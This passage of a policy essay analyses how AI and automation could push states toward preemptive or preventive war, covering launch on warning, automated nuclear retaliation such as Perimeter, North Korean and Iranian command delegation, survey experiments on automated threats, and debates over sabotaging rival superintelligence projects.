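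These numbers are the government's own beliefs, so a false belief has the same effect as a true one. If its launchers are well hidden but its leaders think enemy software can find them all, they will fire when they put the chance of attack at 85 percent, although they would have done better to wait. Horowitz expects militaries to overrate their own AI systems at first, and a frightened rival could overrate them too. The leading state would struggle to correct the mistake, because it would deny being able to find the launchers even if it were planning to destroy them.

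A weaker state has reason to fear losing its weapons. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, Iranian missile and drone fire fell within about a week, while the United States reported hitting major launch sites, according to The National's *Iran's president says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks* (2026). Iran's experience shows how much a state can lose by waiting, but it is not an example of a state that fired first for this reason, because Iran fired after the attack had begun.

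### Launch on warning

A vulnerable state can try to guarantee retaliation instead of attacking first. Launch on warning lets it act on a report of incoming missiles, which is usually better evidence than a guess about the enemy's intentions but may be wrong.

Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In quiet times, when the daily chance of a real attack might be one in 100,000, about 99 alarms in 100 are false, and a sensible operator will doubt them. In a crisis, the daily chance of attack might rise to one in 100, and about 10 alarms in 11 would then be real. But if the state, out of nervousness, has also made its sensors more sensitive, so that false alarms come on one day in 50, only one alarm in three is real, even though the crisis gives operators good reason to trust the system.

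On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction to his superiors. Horowitz thinks that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. That is hard to know, since Soviet leaders might also have doubted the report, but they would have had only minutes to do so.

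Oko did not use machine learning. Horowitz worries that a state with a better system might remove officers like Petrov, or that the officers might stop questioning its warnings. He cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people who monitored a system with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Time pressure would probably make this worse, because hurried people rely more on quick, intuitive judgments.

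Distrust can also be dangerous, because officers may not believe software that correctly identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz therefore puts much of his hope in training operators to know what a system can and can't do. Many weaker states face a more basic difficulty, since launch on warning requires satellites or long-range radars. A state without them may have to guarantee retaliation in some other way.

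### Letting others fire

A ruler can arrange for someone else to give the launch order. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), an analysis of North Korea's nuclear command, describes how hard this is for Kim Jong Un, who wants both total control and certain retaliation. If he names a successor to make the decision, the successor might become a rival, or might choose to stay alive rather than avenge him. If he gives the order himself and leaves the details to his officers, he might wait too long, or give it too early out of fear.

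Kim could also authorize commanders in advance to fire if they lost contact with him. This would keep the weapons ready, but a commander might know little about what was happening elsewhere. Suppose 20 commanders have this authority, and each has a 1 percent chance of firing by mistake during a crisis. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one fires by mistake is about 18 percent. To limit the danger, Kim could give advance authority only to units with short-range weapons and keep the long-range missiles under his own control.

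Iran has delegated control of its conventional weapons. The Indian defense research center CAPSS (2026) describes a "mosaic defence" of 31 provincial commands, each with its own intelligence service, missiles, drones and authority to act on instructions issued in advance. Iran reasonably feared that attacks on its leaders would disrupt central command. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* recounts that US and Israeli strikes on Iranian commanders had made it harder for Iran to coordinate its retaliation.

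Delegation may also make attacks harder to stop. In March 2026, after Iranian weapons hit Oman, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi blamed military units that were "independent and somewhat isolated" and acting on general instructions (The Soufan Center, 2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian apologized for the attacks on the Gulf states, but they resumed almost immediately (The National, 2026).

The Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* disputes that isolated units were responsible for the strikes. Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the United Arab Emirates on the first day, and attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours, which suggests a plan. Araghchi also had an obvious reason to deny that his government had ordered the strikes on Oman. But a planned campaign can still be hard to end once the units carrying it out are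 cut off from the capital. If those units had nuclear weapons, a delay of a few hours in stopping them could be catastrophic.

### Automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union took a different approach with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once officers had switched the system on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. Specialists disagree about the details and about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

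In one respect, Perimeter was safer than launch on warning. A Soviet leader who doubted an alarm could wait, because retaliation would follow if the attack was real. The system also responded to explosions instead of radar or satellite signals, which are easier to misread. But an accidental nuclear explosion during a communications failure could have looked like an attack that had killed the leadership. The officer in the bunker could still have hesitated, though with little information, and a fully automated version would remove that safeguard.

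North Korea adopted similar language in a September 2022 law. The law gives Kim "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons and requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. It also allows preemptive nuclear use if an attack on important targets, including the leadership, seems imminent.

"Automatic" here probably means a strike planned in advance, not one decided by a computer. 38 North reads the clause as a prepared order to fire particular weapons at particular targets, since the law also creates a command organization, appointed by Kim, to assist him from decision to execution. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* expects this organization's role to be nominal. On either reading, few people would be in a position to reconsider the plan once Kim was dead. The trigger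 is also vague. A conventional raid that knocked out a few communications centers might count as endangering the command system, even if the attacker did not intend to kill Kim.

The clause is meant to discourage an attack on Kim, but it could also encourage one. If everything depends on a single order from Kim, an enemy that thinks it can block that order has a strong reason to try. 38 North warned that Kim could face pressure to use his weapons before he lost them if he doubted that the system would work in wartime.

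North Korea has since revised its constitution, and Article 89 now states that Kim "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the command organization. The Institute for the Study of War treats this as North Korea's first mention of delegation. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), it probably just publicizes longstanding plans, including those in the 2022 law. The earlier 38 North analysis found nothing in that law handing launch authority to a successor, which supports the institute's reading of the text. Neither reading can establish what Kim's secret orders contain.

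Cole (2026) reported in *North Korea drops new constitution* that North Korea published the constitution online in November 2026. Publishing it helps if the aim is to prevent an attack on Kim, since a plan to retaliate can deter attackers only if they know about it.

### Which states will automate?

Horowitz predicts that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. A confident state gains little from a faster response and still runs the risk of malfunction, but a vulnerable state may accept that risk because it fears losing its ability to retaliate. Horowitz names North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, as states that might be tempted to take it. He contrasts them with the United States, whose officials have shown little enthusiasm for automating nuclear decisions and promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop".

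The evidence so far fits the prediction but does not test it well. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations less priority than AI for planning, intelligence and office work. The reason might be confidence in American submarines and missiles, or only that other uses are easier and more urgent.

Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon underwater drone, seems to support Horowitz, but its huge arsenal makes it an odd example of a state without a secure second strike. Horowitz explains this interest by a different kind of vulnerability, Russia's conventional inferiority to the United States, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He also argues that autocrats may like automation because they distrust their own officers. Since Russia and North Korea are both autocracies,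 we can't tell from their behavior which explanation is right.

China is an autocracy with a much smaller arsenal than the United States, yet in November 2024 it publicly agreed that humans must control nuclear weapons. Such a pledge is hard to verify, but China may have less need to automate because it is building more weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, expect its arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. North Korea is expanding its arsenal too, so a state may respond to vulnerability by both automating and building more weapons.

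### Threats that a leader can't take back

Schwartz and Horowitz's August 2026 article is mainly about another reason to automate control of nuclear weapons, which is to make a state's threats more believable. Perimeter was defensive, since it was meant to guarantee retaliation. But an automated threat could also support an attack, for example if Russia invaded a country such as Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened.

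Such a threat is normally hard to believe, because NATO could retaliate and Russia's leaders would have good reason to back down at the last moment. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the situation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer similarly gives up the ability to back down.

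*Delegating Destruction* reports evidence from three survey experiments. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

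| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower with automation, but the difference was not statistically significant |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | About 39 percent in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation |

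The second experiment used milder wording and did not state explicitly that a computer would make the final decision. The results from the members of Parliament matter most because members are closer to real decisions, but these results only partly support the argument. The members were less willing to defy an automated threat even though they thought Russia no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less certain of their estimates, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The August article states that automation made the threats more credible, which is true of the public samples but not of the parliamentary one.

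In both versions of the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on. In a real crisis, a government would have trouble proving this and would have an obvious reason to bluff, so others could doubt its threat. Even without that doubt, between 42 and 47 percent of participants in the first experiment supported defying Russia, so a believable threat might not work either.

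For a state with weaker conventional forces, an automated threat could seem an easy alternative to attacking. But the system in the experiment would fire the first nuclear weapon in response to conventional forces, whereas Perimeter waited for a nuclear explosion. A false alarm like the one in 1983 could therefore start a nuclear war. NATO would also have a reason to hack or destroy the system before using its aircraft, and Russia might fear such an attack and act sooner.

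### The weaker state's own surprise attack

A weaker state may strike first out of fear, but also because drones and hacking can offer it an opportunity, especially against a leading state that keeps its best equipment at a few large bases. The value of this opportunity depends heavily on surprise.

Suppose the weaker state sends 200 drones, costing $50,000 each, against an airfield where aircraft worth $80 million each stand in the open. If the attack is a surprise, 10 percent of the drones get through and each wrecks one plane. The raid costs $10 million and destroys 20 aircraft worth $1.6 billion. Once the leading state is on alert, perhaps only 2 percent get through, and half of those hit empty parking spaces because the aircraft have dispersed, so the raid destroys two planes. Losing 20 aircraft would hardly weaken an air force of 2,000, but it would be a serious loss if only 60 were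 close enough to fight over the island.

The weaker state therefore has to act before the leading state moves its aircraft, just as the leading state may want to act before the launchers leave their garages. Each side's sensible precautions can make the other think it is losing its chance to strike. Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian air bases showed that cheap drones can seriously damage aircraft on the ground.

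The leading state's networks are also tempting targets, especially if its forces can't fight well without them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) expected powerful rivals to attack American command links early in a war, using antisatellite weapons, cyberattacks or the cutting of undersea cables. A state can prepare a cyberattack without moving any troops. But the attack depends on a flaw that the defender may repair at any time, so hackers also face use-it-or-lose-it pressure. The damage is hard to predict and often temporary, so a weaker state would probably use a cyberattack to gain a few hours for its drones or landing force, not to win the war by itself.

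Weaker states can acquire some of these weapons more easily than others. Leys noted that developers of self-driving cars were already solving many of the problems weapons designers face, such as recognizing people in poor visibility, but he expected only the most advanced militaries to build highly capable autonomous weapons soon. Simpler drones have spread much further. By March 9, 2026, Iran had fired over 2,000 drones and more than 500 ballistic missiles at targets in the Gulf, according to The National. These attacks came after the war had begun, so they show how many weapons a weaker state can launch but not how much it could gain from surprise.

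Drones that can fight without a data link add the risk of an unintended first shot. Leys argued that no designer can make an autonomous weapon perfectly predictable without making it easy for a more adaptable enemy to beat. Commanders may therefore not know when such a weapon will fire first. He compared the problem to stock-trading programs that react to each other faster than people can follow. In the "flash crash" of 2010, such programs wiped about a trillion dollars off the market within minutes, as Schwartz and Horowitz recall. The market recovered, but a government might not be able to undo an exchange of fire, and a recorder inside the weapon could explain the mistake only afterward.

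### When a likely defeat still seems worth risking

The strongest objection to this argument is that a much weaker state has little to gain by striking first. A well-planned raid might destroy some aircraft and disable some sensors, but most of the leading state's forces would survive, and its public would be angry. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is the best-known example. A government that cares about survival should tolerate a great deal before starting a war it will probably lose.

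The earlier calculation supports this objection when the weaker state's chances are poor whichever side moves first. The table below extends the calculation to other situations. The second, third and fourth columns give the government's own estimate of its chance of survival.

| Situation | If it fires first | If the enemy strikes first | If nobody attacks | It fires if it thinks the chance of attack is above |
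|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little to gain from firing | 12% | 10% | 100% | 98% |
| Vulnerable launchers, as before | 30% | 10% | 100% | 78% |
| The government is in danger even in peace | 30% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| It hopes the war will stay limited | 60% | 10% | 100% | 44% |

In the first case, the government should wait unless an attack is almost certain. But leaders sometimes become convinced that an attack is coming, perhaps because of a false alarm, and then even a tiny advantage from firing first can seem decisive. Intelligence that a strike will come tonight is more dangerous than a general belief that the enemy is hostile, which leaves time to disperse forces or negotiate.

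The objection also weakens if the government expects to fall even without a war, perhaps because it faces an uprising or an ultimatum that would end its rule. Waiting then does much less to protect it, and it would fire at a 50 percent chance of attack instead of 78 percent. If it thought peace gave it less than a 30 percent chance of survival, it would fire even if it expected no attack, and the strike would no longer be preemptive. The calculation counts only the government's survival. Leaders who also cared about the people who would die in retaliation would need better odds before they fired, but a ruler who expects to be killed anyway may not.

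In this example, the hope of a limited war lowers the threshold most, and North Korea's forces suggest how that hope might arise. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that the country has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons. Its long-range missiles threaten American cities, which could make the United States hesitate to defend South Korea. Its short-range weapons threaten the South, and its forces have simulated nuclear strikes on airbases, ports and command posts there. Kim might therefore believe that he could stop an invasion with a few nuclear weapons and that the United States would settle rather than risk its own cities.

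Kim's command system may not suit that plan. 38 North argued in 2022 that automatic retaliation works only for a single, massive response. A limited nuclear war would require leaders who could survive, follow events and decide when to stop. Automatic retaliation is meant to ensure a response after Kim's death, but it would make the war harder to limit if he died early in it.

Iran also hoped to shape the outcome of a war it couldn't win outright. The National reported that Iran struck the Gulf states to press President Trump to end the air strikes. But Iran adopted this strategy after the United States and Israel had attacked it, when it no longer had to weigh the risk of starting a war.

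The leading state's demands can also affect whether the weaker state strikes first. The weaker government can give up the island and survive if that is all the leading state demands. But if the leading state also threatens to remove the government, conceding no longer offers safety, and the weaker state has more reason to fire its launchers before it loses them.

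## Attacks meant to stop a rival's lead in AI from becoming decisive

A leading state can frighten a weaker rival without threatening it, because it cannot credibly promise how it will behave once it is stronger. Suppose the leading state offers its rival a generous, permanent share of an island's disputed waters. In a few years, the leading state's advantage in AI may let it take all of the waters at little risk, and nobody will be able to hold it to the bargain. The weaker state may therefore prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance of winning.

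Attacking to stop a rival's lead from becoming decisive reflects the commitment problem behind preventive war. The declining state expects no attack and may even think its rival's promises sincere, but the rival's leaders or their successors will be free to break them. The rival could offer compensation in advance, but it can't give up more than everything in dispute, and that may not be enough.

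### How large a decline makes war worthwhile

Suppose the prize is worth 1 per year to whoever holds all of it. The lagging state, B, would win a war with probability q this year and with a lower probability, q', from next year on. War reduces B's benefit by c per year. B values a benefit only d times as much if it comes a year later. If we scale the total so that a permanent benefit of 1 per year counts as 1, this year has a weight of 1 − d and all later years together have a weight of d.

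Fighting now is worth q − c to B. If B waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole prize for this year, which is worth 1 − d. Suppose that afterward B gets only what it could win by fighting, q' − c per year. B then attacks, even when offered everything today, if

d(q − q') > (1 − d)(1 − q + c).

The left side is what B loses later by becoming weaker, and the right side is what B gains by holding everything for one year instead of fighting. With d = 0.9, q = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the right side is 0.08, so a fall in B's chance of winning from 40 to about 31 percent is enough for war.

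This small figure depends on the harsh assumption that the rival later keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's model, by contrast, the declining state offers its rival just enough to prevent an attack and keeps the rest. The table compares the two assumptions. Following Powell, it treats war as destroying part of the prize, here a fifth. Fighting now is worth 0.32 to B in every row.

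| B's later chance of winning | Value of waiting if the rival keeps the savings | Value of waiting if B keeps the savings |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| 15% | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Under the harsh assumption, a fall of about 9 points still leads to war, but under Powell's the fall must be about 34 points, to below 6 percent. Both figures are lower for more patient states. As d approaches 1, any decline is a reason for war under the harsh assumption, while Powell's still requires a fall of 25 points. Real bargains probably lie between the two assumptions, so 9 points is best read as the smallest decline that could cause war with these numbers.

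A rival's decisive lead in AI would be an extreme decline for B, because B's later chance of winning would be close to zero. B would then attack under either assumption if war destroyed a fifth of the prize. If war destroyed half of it, as a nuclear war easily might, B would not attack under Powell's assumption, however far its chances were going to fall. B's decision therefore depends largely on whether it can stop its rival by means much less destructive than war.

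### Threatened sabotage and the Manhattan Trap

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They also expect the threat of sabotage to discourage such projects. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

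In their account, a rival has reason to attack a project to build superintelligence whether or not the developers can control the result. The developers' government could dominate everyone else if they keep control, and everyone is in danger if they lose it. The rival could begin with spying, then secretly sabotage the new system's training, then openly hack the power or cooling of the project's data centers, and bomb them only as a last resort.

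Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, see the same motive but draw a more worried conclusion. They respond to Americans who want a crash program, like the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence first. Advocates assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and point out that they also give China and Russia a reason to attack the American program. They call such an attack preemptive, but by the usual definition it would be preventive, since the attacker would fear future weakness rather than an imminent strike.

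They consider three ways out of the trap and find a problem with each. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might keep the program secret, but its power use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away. Or the rivals might hold off attacking because they thought they could win the race themselves, but the race would then have to be so close that nobody had time for safety.

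Katzke and Futerman therefore favor a verified agreement not to build superintelligence. They describe the choice as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. This threshold depends on how dangerous winning would be. If winning were safer, so that racing alone were worth 9.5 instead of 2, a state would need to be 67 percent sure that its rival would hold back.

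Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a race would lead to an attack. They list three dangers for a state that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may cause a war, and humans may lose control of the AI. They think preventive war is possible but see good reasons why governments might hold back.

All three arguments rely on a lagging government believing that the lead would be decisive, that it can see the lead coming, that sabotage would work and that it can contain the retaliation. If one of these beliefs is weak, the case for attacking can fail even if the others are strong. Suppose the government rates its present position at 100, life under a rival with a decisive lead at 20, and a major war at 0. If it thinks the rival's project has a 50 percent chance of proving decisive, doing nothing has an expected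 value of 60. Sabotage that works half the time would halve that chance, giving an expected value of 80 if it doesn't start a war, so the government should accept up to a 25 percent risk of war.

| Chance the lead would be decisive | Chance sabotage stops it | Highest acceptable risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 6% |
| 10% | 50% | 4% |

### Would the lead be decisive, and would anyone see it coming?

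Katzke and Futerman think a lead would be decisive only if military power jumped suddenly and the leader could defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If power grew gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to defeat a deterrent, such as sensors that reveal submarines or a missile defense that stops all retaliation. Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive even very advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that humans can settle the question, and compare us to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them.

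Karl Mueller, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders expect of advanced AI matters more for stability than what it can do. He therefore advises the leading state not to oversell the technology's military value, though AI companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese planner who took this literally would put the chance of a decisive lead much higher than Fearon does.

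The planner would also have to know how close the Americans were. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* judges that China will follow American projects closely and that American security is probably too weak to prevent it. It also notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can grow into superintelligence, so a government with excellent intelligence could still misjudge what it means.

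*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence about AI progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that governments have no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that AI can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experience of it. They think this complacency may make preventive war less likely, though a visible *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones, could end that complacency.

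It is hard to believe both that a lead would be decisive and that a rival would see it coming. Gradual progress gives a rival time to respond but also time to catch up, while sudden progress could be decisive but leaves little time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that fully automated AI research might fit ten years of development into one. At that pace, the leader would make the equivalent of five years' progress if its rival took six months to notice and decide. To be sure of acting in time, the rival would have to attack based on a forecast, and might hit a data center that was only running a chatbot.

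Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this risk through inspections in which an AI system would examine a data center's code and report only whether the owners were building a dangerous model, so inspectors would not learn trade secrets. The researchers describe the idea as speculative. It would help only if governments could agree on what counts as dangerous, and they face the same difficulty in choosing a threshold for attack.

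### Would sabotage work, and could it stay small?

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is relatively easy. Spies could read a company's messages through an undiscovered flaw in its phones or chat software. Large training runs, the computations that produce new models, are hard to predict even without interference, so hackers could ruin one and leave its owners thinking they had made a mistake. Underground data centers would be protected from missiles, but they could take three to five times as long to build, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still be open to hackers.

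The critics think the number of targets matters more. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's country without nuclear weapons. An attacker might need to hit only a few if the rival put its most advanced work in one place. Katzke and Futerman point out that strict security can lead to this concentration, which makes a project easier to guard against theft but also easier to destroy with one attack.

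Spying could also make sabotage unnecessary. A state that can monitor a rival's project closely enough to know when to attack may be able to copy its results. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader, whose rivals will keep up if they can steal its work and may attack if they can't. Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely and then put the technology to use faster than the United States. A preventive attack would be counterproductive for such a state because it would destroy the research its spies were collecting.

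Sabotage may also only delay a project. If the leader is 12 months from its goal and the laggard 24, an attack that costs the leader 6 months halves the gap. If the leader retaliates in kind, the gap returns to 12 months and both have lost 6. Mueller doubts that the threat of such retaliation would deter a state that was losing badly, which might accept the exchange as a chess player gives up a rook to take a queen. The leader values its AI sector more than the laggard values its own, so the leader may have to threaten something other than AI, which would raise the risk of war.

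A secret attack avoids retaliation only if the victim can't identify the attacker. Mueller notes that this makes small, deniable attacks hard to deter, though attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. When saboteurs can disguise attacks as ordinary faults, a nervous government can also mistake a real fault for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their readiness to sabotage widely known, which would help a victim recognize an attack but would also make governments quicker to suspect one.

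Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might expect to contain a war because both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange. They also think the option of using hackers or conventional missiles makes an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect a milder response. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless activity. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think it might do so again to prevent a decisive shift in power. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because factories there make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

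The disagreement over sabotage leads to opposite advice about defense. Hendrycks and colleagues want the leading powers to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972. They also want states to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) instead advises the United States to make its AI industry better able to survive attack, without trying to win the race or slow it. In terms of the last table, resilience lowers the chance that sabotage works, so the laggard is less tempted to try it. But if a rival thinks the lead would be decisive and can no longer stop it with small attacks, it may turn to larger ones. Frelinger and Mueller's advice is therefore safer if governments doubt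 that a lead in AI would be decisive, or have nuclear forces they trust.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the greatest danger comes before advanced AI arrives, while each government is guessing at the other's progress. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under similar uncertainty. The dangerous period before advanced AI would be shorter if AI developed faster, and openly enough for rivals to follow its progress. Kreps also expects advanced AI to help governments predict how a rival would read a blockade or a troop movement, which could prevent some misjudgments.

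The benefit of a faster transition depends on how much the speed raises the risk of war each year. A slow transition lasting 10 years, with a 5 percent risk of war each year, would have a total risk of about 40 percent. A 3-year transition at the same annual risk would have a total risk of 14 percent. But if the faster pace tripled the annual risk to 15 percent, the total would be about 39 percent. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that fierce competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and makes international crises likely.

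The commitment problem is another reason for doubt. In Powell's model, with the numbers used earlier, B attacks if its chance of winning will drop from 40 percent to zero within a year. If the same drop takes four years, at 10 points a year, B stays at peace because its rival can compensate it for each small loss. A faster shift in power therefore makes an attack more tempting, even though it leaves less time for misunderstandings.

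Better information doesn't solve this problem, since both states in Powell's model already know everything relevant. Powell's historical example is Britain, whose leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims for years and made concessions. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, they became more confident about what he wanted and concluded that they would rather fight than give it to him. Openness about AI could likewise lead a government to choose war if it showed that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead.

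Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a different benefit in uncertainty. In their game, two states decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When neither state is sure that a sprint would succeed, pausing makes sense in more situations. But the model leaves out attacks, and the states in it are uncertain about the technology, while Kreps worries about uncertainty over a rival's abilities and intentions.

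Kreps's proposal needs both speed and openness, and Kreps concedes that a state may fall behind if it discloses its progress while its rival doesn't. Speed without openness would shorten the warning time and leave governments guessing about their rivals' progress. In 2025, Kreps assumed that advanced general AI was 15 to 30 years away, but Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect it within a decade. If those shorter forecasts are right, the period of uncertainty will be short even if no one deliberately hurries, and openness would be the more useful part of the proposal.

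### The leader's reason to strike before its lead fades

The preventive-war condition applies to a leader that fears losing a decisive lead as well as to a laggard that fears its rival will gain one, and the leader's threshold is lower. With d = 0.9 and c = 0.2, a laggard with a 40 percent chance of winning attacks if it expects that chance to fall by more than about 9 points. A leader with an 80 percent chance attacks if it expects a fall of more than about 4 points, because it gains less from being offered the whole prize for a year. Under Powell's assumption the thresholds are much higher, at 34 points for the laggard and 30 for the leader.

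Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves or to deny them to their rivals. Mueller thinks a preventive attack could appeal to a state that had already developed such AI and was determined to keep its advantage. A state with a monopoly would know what the technology could do, while a laggard would still be relying on forecasts. The leader might also have better tools for an attack. But it would have to believe that its rival would catch up soon and that an attack would delay this for a long time. Both are hard to know if the rival can steal or rediscover the same methods.

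Preventive attacks on rivals have been considered before. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack.

A state may also want to end an expensive rivalry even if its position isn't getting worse. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about paying forever for forces strong enough to deter the Soviet Union. If the burden threatened to bring war or dictatorship anyway, he wrote, the United States might have to consider whether its duty was to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". A government that expected an AI race to absorb much of its budget for decades could reason the same way.

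A preventive motive on one side can also create a preemptive motive on the other. If the leader thinks the laggard is about to sabotage its data centers, it may attack the laggard's hackers or missiles first. If the laggard sees the leader preparing, it can't easily tell whether the leader means to protect its data centers or to disarm the laggard. Both governments may then fear an attack within days, although their dispute began over what one of them might be able to do in several years.

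## Who struck first in past and recent wars

Governments have rarely started a war because they expected an attack within days. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the wars since 1815 and counted only three cases in which the attacker moved mainly for that reason: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on its Arab neighbors in 1967.

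According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, Reiter thinks preemptive wars are rare because leaders know that a crisis can push both sides to shoot first, so they use diplomacy to avoid wars they don't want. The RAND researchers add that leaders who plan an attack usually try to hide it, which leaves the victim without the warning that preemption requires. Intelligent sensors and software could expose more of these preparations, which would give more governments a chance to preempt but also more time to disperse their forces or negotiate.

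### Counting the wars

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated that 29 percent of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were preemptive or preventive, a much higher figure than Reiter's. He relied on databases rather than studying each government's motives. In these databases, political scientists had recorded who first attacked in strength and which states were *revisionist*, meaning they wanted to overturn the existing situation. Lindley treated every other state as a *status quo* power and reasoned that such a state would attack a revisionist only if it felt compelled to.

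| Attacker | Target | Wars | Preemptive or preventive? | Attacker's average share of both sides' power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisionist | Status quo | 53 | No | 70% |
| Status quo | Revisionist | 15 | Yes | 45% |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | 9 | Perhaps | About 52% (with the next row) |
| Status quo | Status quo | 2 | Probably | About 52% (with the row above) |

Lindley's lowest estimate, 19 percent of the wars, counts only the 15 clear cases. His highest, 33 percent, adds the 11 uncertain ones. To choose a figure in between, he compared the strength of the attackers. On average, the 11 uncertain attackers were about as strong as a group of eight typical status quo attackers and three typical revisionists would be. He therefore added eight wars to the 15, which gives 23 wars, or 29 percent.

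Because this step assumes that weak attackers are usually frightened, the 29 percent can't serve as evidence that fear drives weak states to attack. The 15 clear cases don't rely on that assumption. Their attackers were only a little weaker than their targets, with 45 percent of the combined power, though Lindley calls them desperate and they won less often than the revisionists (7 wars out of 15, compared with 35 out of 53). Lindley's measure of power combines population, city dwellers, steel output, energy use, soldiers and military spending. It doesn't directly measure the quality of weapons, so we can't tell from it whether the attacker led in technology.

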